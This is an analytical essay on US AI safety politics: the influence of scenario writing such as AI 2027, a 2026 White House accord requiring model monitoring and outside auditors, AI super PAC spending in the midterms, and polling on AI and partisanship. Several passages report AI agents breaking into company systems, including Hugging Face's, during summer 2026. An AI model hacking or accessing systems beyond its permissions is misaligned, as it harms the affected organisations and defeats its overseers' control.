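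Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a paper led by Daniel Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

*AI 2027* reached the second most senior person in the government, and he took it seriously enough to discuss it, but he stressed the race it warns about. A scenario leaves readers free to choose what to emphasize. A reader who thinks the losing country will be at the winner's mercy can find support for that in *AI 2027*, even though everybody loses in the race ending.

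No decision clearly followed from Vance reading *AI 2027*. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, did include research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and a role for CAISI in testing models for national security risks. But CAISI's predecessor was already testing models, and many groups had sent the White House similar advice. Drafts showing that the plan changed after Vance read *AI 2027* would be good evidence of influence, but nobody has published any.

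There is less public evidence that *Situational Awareness* influenced government policy. Its most famous endorsement came from Ivanka Trump in September 2024, but she held no office. Two later government documents seem related to it. That October, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that dealt with protecting AI companies from foreign spies. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence.

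Biden's 2023 order commissioned the memorandum about seven months before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, so he can't have prompted it, though he could have influenced its contents. The commission's proposal is closer to his language, but other people had made the Manhattan Project comparison before him, and Congress didn't create the proposed programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in science, and also compared it to the Manhattan Project. It was nothing like the secret government takeover Aschenbrenner had predicted.

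This kind of writing may matter more by recruiting or worrying people than by changing any one decision. That influence would be very hard to detect, and it could also be harmful. If a scenario about an AI race convinces one official to slow down and another to race, its effect on risk depends on which of them has more power.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed the accord with Trump on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's name for AI.

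Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls. The accord had no dates at first. In October the administration's AI task force adopted its charter, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), and on 3 December it agreed deadlines with the six companies:

| What the accord asks for | What the companies agreed in December |
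|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

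Stan (2026) gives the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also has no penalties. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and promised on the same day that the government wouldn't limit AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force.

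On paper, outside audits go beyond what SB 53 requires, and safety advocates had tried and failed to get them into that law. But a company can choose a friendly auditor and decide which records the auditor sees. METR and Redwood Research faced similar limits when they investigated the Hugging Face hack. A useful audit would need a published standard, full access and a public summary, and the accord guarantees none of these.

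#### Where the text came from

The day after the signing, Semafor published Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026), based on an unnamed source. It traced the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch.

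Two more sources confirmed Semafor's story. Politico then confirmed it with five people, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had also helped with the text. All of them are anonymous, and some may have wanted Zuckerberg to get the credit or the blame. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Still, matching reports from two newsrooms are much better evidence than a single source. Zuckerberg also defended the accord to reporters as something "the whole industry could come to".

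The accord's text also looks like the work of business people. Its internal controls, internal audit team, outside auditor and board committee are how large companies already supervise their accounts. The idea could also have come from researchers, who have proposed audits of AI for years, but anyone who runs a public company would know this arrangement without having read a paper on AI safety.

#### The regulator it may have replaced

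In July, the White House had been considering a stronger measure, an independent regulator to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is the private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerages. Its members pay for it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and reviews its rules. An AI version would have tested models before release.

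Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed this model in a July essay and briefed White House officials, according to Zhang's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting. This is a good example of expert advice reaching the right people, but it is also company advice, because Hassabis runs one of the laboratories the body would regulate.

Zuckerberg objected to Trump's plan for an AI regulator in a call with him in mid-August. Accounts differ on how hard he pushed. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) presents the call as part of a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the White House. According to *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), Trump made the call, and Zuckerberg didn't ask him to drop the plan but wanted the regulator's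 staff to share Trump's preference for light regulation. In an August essay, Zuckerberg had argued that delaying models by even a month would endanger America's lead over China.

David Sacks preferred voluntary ratings, like those that film studios use. Zhang writes that in May, Sacks had persuaded Trump in one phone call to call off the signing of an AI order on the day of the ceremony.

By September, the White House had a plan for a regulator, but the accord Trump signed did not include one. Nobody has shown that the accord killed the plan, which still had powerful opponents. But the accord's value depends heavily on how it affected the plan, because a voluntary promise, like a modest law, can do more harm than good if it makes a much stronger measure even slightly less likely.

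#### Why it happened in September

The rogue AI agents of summer 2026 influenced the accord's text. Mascellino notes that companies must ensure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, and that three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has similar wording. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far.

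The White House was interested in oversight before the incidents. Trump's staff had an AI order ready to sign in May, two months before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The hacks probably made it embarrassing to do nothing and led to the clause about hacking.

The election is a plausible reason for the timing. Trump held the lunch five weeks before the midterms, and Rugaber and colleagues say it was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. The companies had another reason to sign. They were preparing for a Democratic Congress, according to Gold's *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026), and a company that already has auditors can tell new legislators that it doesn't need a law. The administration also set deadlines a month after the vote, which it would have had little reason to do if the accord had been only a campaign event.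 The companies' motive became stronger once Democrats had won.

Safety advocates have the weakest claim to credit for the accord itself. None of the reports describes a safety group taking part in the negotiations or credits one with a clause. Advocates may have helped indirectly by making audits a familiar idea and explaining to journalists why the hacks mattered. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who was calling for a slowdown, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

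Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The advocates clearly wanted something other than the accord. The best-supported explanation is that company leaders wrote the accord, the hacks and the election made Trump want one, and safety research contributed at most some of its vocabulary.

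## Election spending, public opinion and the risk of partisan backlash

The companies signed the White House accord five weeks before the midterm elections, in which four networks of super PACs spent money mainly because of AI. Gage describes who backed them and what they wanted:

| Network | Main backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states |
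| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for advanced AI, with support from both parties |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors, under Rob Flaherty of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and Karthik Ganapathy | Defeat candidates who side with the AI industry |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Make AI money so toxic that candidates refuse it |

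In August 2025, backers of the Leading the Future network promised more than $100 million to fight AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. They modeled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the crypto industry used to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish unfriendly ones (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Both networks have a separate arm for each party.

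Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, and Sledge reports that the company barred the group from spending the gift on elections. The super PACs had to find other donors, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. But Anthropic's gift can pay for the nonprofit's staff and lobbying, which frees its other donors to pay for campaigns, so the restriction probably matters less than it seems.

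### Why the totals differ

Published totals for election spending range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. Gage's figure of $72.3 million covers only independent expenditures, meaning money that a group reports to the Federal Election Commission for urging people to vote for or against a candidate. By 6 November, the industry's groups had spent $27.9 million of this and the safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million, although the industry spends far more than safety groups on lobbying.

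*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The trackers may use different definitions of an AI group, or one may include later filings. Sledge's $50.7 million covers only the two largest networks' spending in the primaries. The $250 million figure, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), includes about $170 million from crypto, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI, in line with White's tracker.

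Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left in November, a difference of about $80 million, but the industry's groups reported only $27.9 million in independent expenditures. Some of the rest may have paid for staff, consultants, state races and advertisements about AI policy that didn't ask for a vote, and some donors may not yet have paid what they promised.

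Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). AI super PACs accounted for about 2 percent of that.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Much of the AI money went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. By Sledge's count, the two big networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, or 42 percent of their spending on all primaries. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

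Neither side gained much from its spending. Leading the Future helped defeat a legislator who had written an AI safety law, but the winner also supports AI safety. Public First's candidate lost, even though the group spent about 48 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in all of 2025.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future joined the race. Encode had backed Bores's RAISE Act, so Calvin had a reason to present the industry's campaign as a mistake. Bores might also have risen because of Public First's $15 million, or because voters got to know him. These effects are almost impossible to separate because the two opposing campaigns ran in the same race.

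The race's effect on other politicians mattered more to the industry than its result. A legislator considering an AI bill could conclude from the race that the bill would end their career, or that an attack from AI investors would bring them attention and $15 million in support. Leicht's report that congressional leaders were telling members to take no position fits the first conclusion. The industry's retreat fits the second, since by late October only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

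### What the November results show

Public First's results split almost entirely along party lines. Gage lists four Democrats it supported, and all four won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and is now going to Congress. Of the five Republicans on the list, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races that Gage counts. Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". The two networks also took opposite sides in Florida's 25th district, where the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First. The Democratic wave seems to have mattered more there than either network's position on AI.

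The populist groups had a perfect record on paper. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. But both groups count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten targets between them, nine of them Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and independents voted for them by 56 to 39 percent, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Suppose each of the nine Republicans had a 90 percent chance of losing without any help from the populists. The chance that all nine would lose anyway is

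0.9⁹ = 39 percent

If each of the other nine targets had an 80 percent chance of losing, the chance that all nine would lose is 13 percent. The true figure could be higher in both cases, because a national swing makes candidates of the same party lose together. That swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, the Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race isn't enough to show that the campaign against him worked. Guardrails Alliance also started its general election campaign late. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported the launch on 7 October, less than four weeks before the vote.

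#### Why a high win rate means little

A group can get a high win rate by supporting favourites. Fairshake boasted that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The AI networks had similar records in the primaries. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates who had faced a primary had won, as had 10 of Public First's 11. Groups with opposite aims can both win more than 90 percent of their races if they mostly spend in different ones.

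Statistics about losing candidates have a similar problem. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records that favoured the AI industry. This means little without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. The 13 also include Tom Kean Jr., whom the Center for AI Policy had endorsed, so the loss of a Republican sympathetic to safety advocates is counted as a defeat for the industry.

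A better test would compare each candidate with similar candidates who got no AI money. Researchers would match them on party, the district's past votes, incumbency and fundraising, then measure how much each one's vote share had changed since the previous election. If Republicans in similar districts lost 8 points on average and the populists' targets lost 9, the campaigns might account for one point of the loss. Even that could overstate their effect, because groups may use private polling to pick opponents who are already doing badly.

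In a 1994 paper, the economist Steven Levitt avoided part of this problem by studying House candidates who had run against each other more than once, so that spending changed while the candidates stayed the same. He found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars, or about $250,000 today, added less than a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share. At the same rate, the $590,428 that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent on Aaron Flint in Montana would have added at most about 0.8 points to his share.

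Later experiments also suggest small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign and found that seeing one shifted people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.7 percentage points. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices in general elections was zero.

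They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. The money spent on Bores therefore had a better chance of changing votes than the money spent on Husted. They also found signs that campaigns could persuade people in general elections when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign took great care to find persuadable voters. The populists' win record doesn't show that taking AI money is now such a position, though they could argue that it is.

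The matched comparison would also be likely to miss effects this small. If swings in similar districts typically differ by about 4 points, detecting a one-point effect would take about 250 funded districts and 250 unfunded ones, but the House has only 435 districts. A super PAC could learn more by showing its advertisements to randomly chosen voters within a district, then surveying them and their neighbours.

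### Support and salience

Most voters now have doubts about AI, but few of them vote on it. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question seems to have been mainly about data centres, since Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe it that way. CBS adds that other issues mattered more.

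A voter can call any number of issues a major factor, so the 56 percent shows that people cared about data centres but not how they ranked them against other issues. Pollsters who made people choose between issues got much lower figures for AI. In an NBC poll in October, 3 percent called AI data centres the country's most important issue. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI was the main reason for 1 percent of votes, the lowest of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In May, 1 percent of likely voters in competitive districts wanted AI to be Congress's top priority (Navigator Research, 2026, *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26*).

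These pollsters supplied the list of issues, whereas the Pew Research Center (2026) let voters answer in their own words when it asked in July which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. The economy came first with 29 percent, and AI was not among the subjects that at least 4 percent of voters named.

Many voters cited issues other than AI in the midterms. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports a survey of 3,000 midterm voters who each chose up to five issues that affected their vote for Congress. Sixty percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 39 percent jobs and the economy, 34 percent healthcare, 33 percent Social Security and Medicare, 33 percent corruption and 30 percent immigration. In a spring survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI and data centres to be among the three issues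 that would matter most to voters.

Even a small group can decide a close race. Suppose 3 percent of voters choose on AI alone and would otherwise have split evenly between the candidates. If 80 percent of them vote for the candidate who wants stricter rules, that candidate's lead grows by

0.03 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 percentage points

With 1 percent of voters, the gain is 0.6 points. A politician in a safe seat can ignore either figure.

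#### How much of it was about catastrophe

In an August survey of 1,000 adults by the University of Massachusetts, 65 percent opposed a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life, such as noise, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). According to Reason magazine, voters worry most about electricity prices. That would tie data centres to the cost of living, the issue that mattered most to voters.

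Some of the anger was broader. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's webinar that people felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one particular thing AI did. That feeling is closer to safety advocates' concerns, but a politician could respond to it with job training as easily as with safety tests.

In a Politico poll from September, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). But none of these surveys measured how many votes this belief changed.

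Voters' particular worries matter for what the new Congress does. Climate Power, an environmental group, asked the incoming Democratic majority to make technology companies pay for their own electricity and grid connections, use new clean power and give communities a say over projects. Congress could do all of that and satisfy many of the voters in the exit poll while leaving the risk from advanced models almost unchanged.

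#### Who made data centres an election issue

Candidates and their parties probably did more than the AI super PACs. Advertisers spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centres, about four times the AI super PACs' total, according to Climate Power's figures from the tracking firm AdImpact. Democrats spent $234 million of this and Republicans $71 million (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). The $311 million presumably includes the full cost of advertisements that mentioned data centres only briefly.

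*The AI Election* (2026), by another campaign group, Tech Oversight, gives a much lower estimate of $60 million, spent by campaigns in 136 races on advertisements about AI and holding technology companies to account. It came out before election day and used a different definition. It found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned big technology companies, so the subject was almost new in campaigns.

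It is less clear whether the advertisements won votes. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't, but they may have been running in harder districts or against Republicans who also opposed data centres. Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns wouldn't have paid for this message without testing it first. Their spending is reasonable evidence that they expected the message to work, although campaigns also copy each other.

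### Whether partisan support causes a backlash

Leicht and others fear that if Democrats adopt AI safety as a cause, Republicans will turn against it, as many did after Biden's order on AI. Republican voters might change their minds about the danger, or Republican politicians might oppose safety laws that their voters still want.

Climate change is an example of an issue that became more partisan. In 1997, Gallup found that almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the Democratic share was more than 30 percentage points higher than the Republican share. People who want AI safety to stay bipartisan worry about a similar split.

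So far, polls on AI haven't followed that pattern. In 2021, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 percent. Democrats became much more concerned, but Republican concern didn't fall, despite Biden's order, the Republican campaign against it and its repeal. These polls predate the 2026 spending, so they don't measure its effect.

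The two parties were further apart on data centres in August 2026, when the Massachusetts survey found that 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed having one nearby. CBS's exit polls in November also found that most Republicans were against data centres. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford told the Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way on local measures to restrict them.

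Voters came to associate the issue with one party. A survey for Climate Power found that neither party had an advantage on data centres in August, but by election day voters in competitive districts preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points. Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on data centres, so it has a reason to publicise this result. If the result is right, a party can become the preferred one on an issue in three months without most of the other party's voters changing sides.

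In Congress, the parties also differ mostly over data centres. Newsweek rated every member's record on a scale from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Congress has held few votes on AI safety, though, and members may divide more sharply when they have to vote on a bill.

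#### The attacks on effective altruism

The Trump administration has tried to discredit the people behind AI safety. In September the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the effective altruism movement of sanctimony, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology dangerous. The movement is easy to attack because 70 percent of members surveyed in 2024 said they leaned left.

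Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. This is some evidence that the attacks failed, but AI agents had also been breaking into companies' systems all summer, which could have frightened people regardless of what officials wrote about effective altruism. The 63 percent in the Politico poll is also a share of all Americans, not just Republicans. A better test would be whether Republicans who had heard of the attacks became less worried about AI than similar Republicans who hadn't.

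The attacks may harm organisations more than they shift public opinion. A Republican senator could keep supporting safety tests but stop meeting groups funded by effective altruists.

#### The argument that popular issues are different

Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that the fear of backlash is mistaken when an issue is already popular. A politician who adopts a position that voters agree with looks better, he says, without making the position look worse. He points out that Trump backed down on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under intense criticism from his opponents. Conservatives also agreed with Bernie Sanders when he opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, even as they insulted him.

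Lovely thinks Trump may be the only person who could order a pause in advanced AI development. Trump would be reluctant because a pause might hurt the stock market, so advocates have to make the issue matter much more to voters. Many of the people with audiences large enough to help do this are partisan. Lovely also wants funders to support groups on the right for the same reason.

His examples show that partisan criticism doesn't always make a president refuse to back down. But he chose cases in which Trump gave way, and tariffs raise prices that people notice every week. Gun control is a less encouraging example. In 2013 around 90 percent of Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but only four Republican senators voted for them and the bill failed. Too few supporters were prepared to punish a senator for voting no.

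Lovely limits his claim to issues as popular and salient as he thinks regulating AI companies has become. Regulation is clearly popular. Whether it is salient enough depends on whether the 56 percent or the 1 to 3 percent is a better guide to what politicians fear. Data centres may already be salient enough, but rules about catastrophic risk probably aren't yet, so the risk of a backlash is greater for the policies that safety advocates care about most.

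He also expects groups on the right to accept money from donors who fund the left, as they do from companies that support both parties. He makes a possible exception for donors widely known as partisans, such as George Soros. The administration's attacks could put effective altruist donors in that category, which would make his plan to fund both sides harder to carry out.

#### Fewer Republican allies

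The election may have made AI safety more partisan without changing anyone's mind. Four of the five Republicans whom Gage lists as Public First's candidates lost, as did Kean, so advocates' allies in the new Congress will be more heavily Democratic than advocates had planned. Democrats won the Senate but hold far fewer than the 67 seats needed to override a veto, so any AI safety law that Trump opposes will still need many Republican votes.
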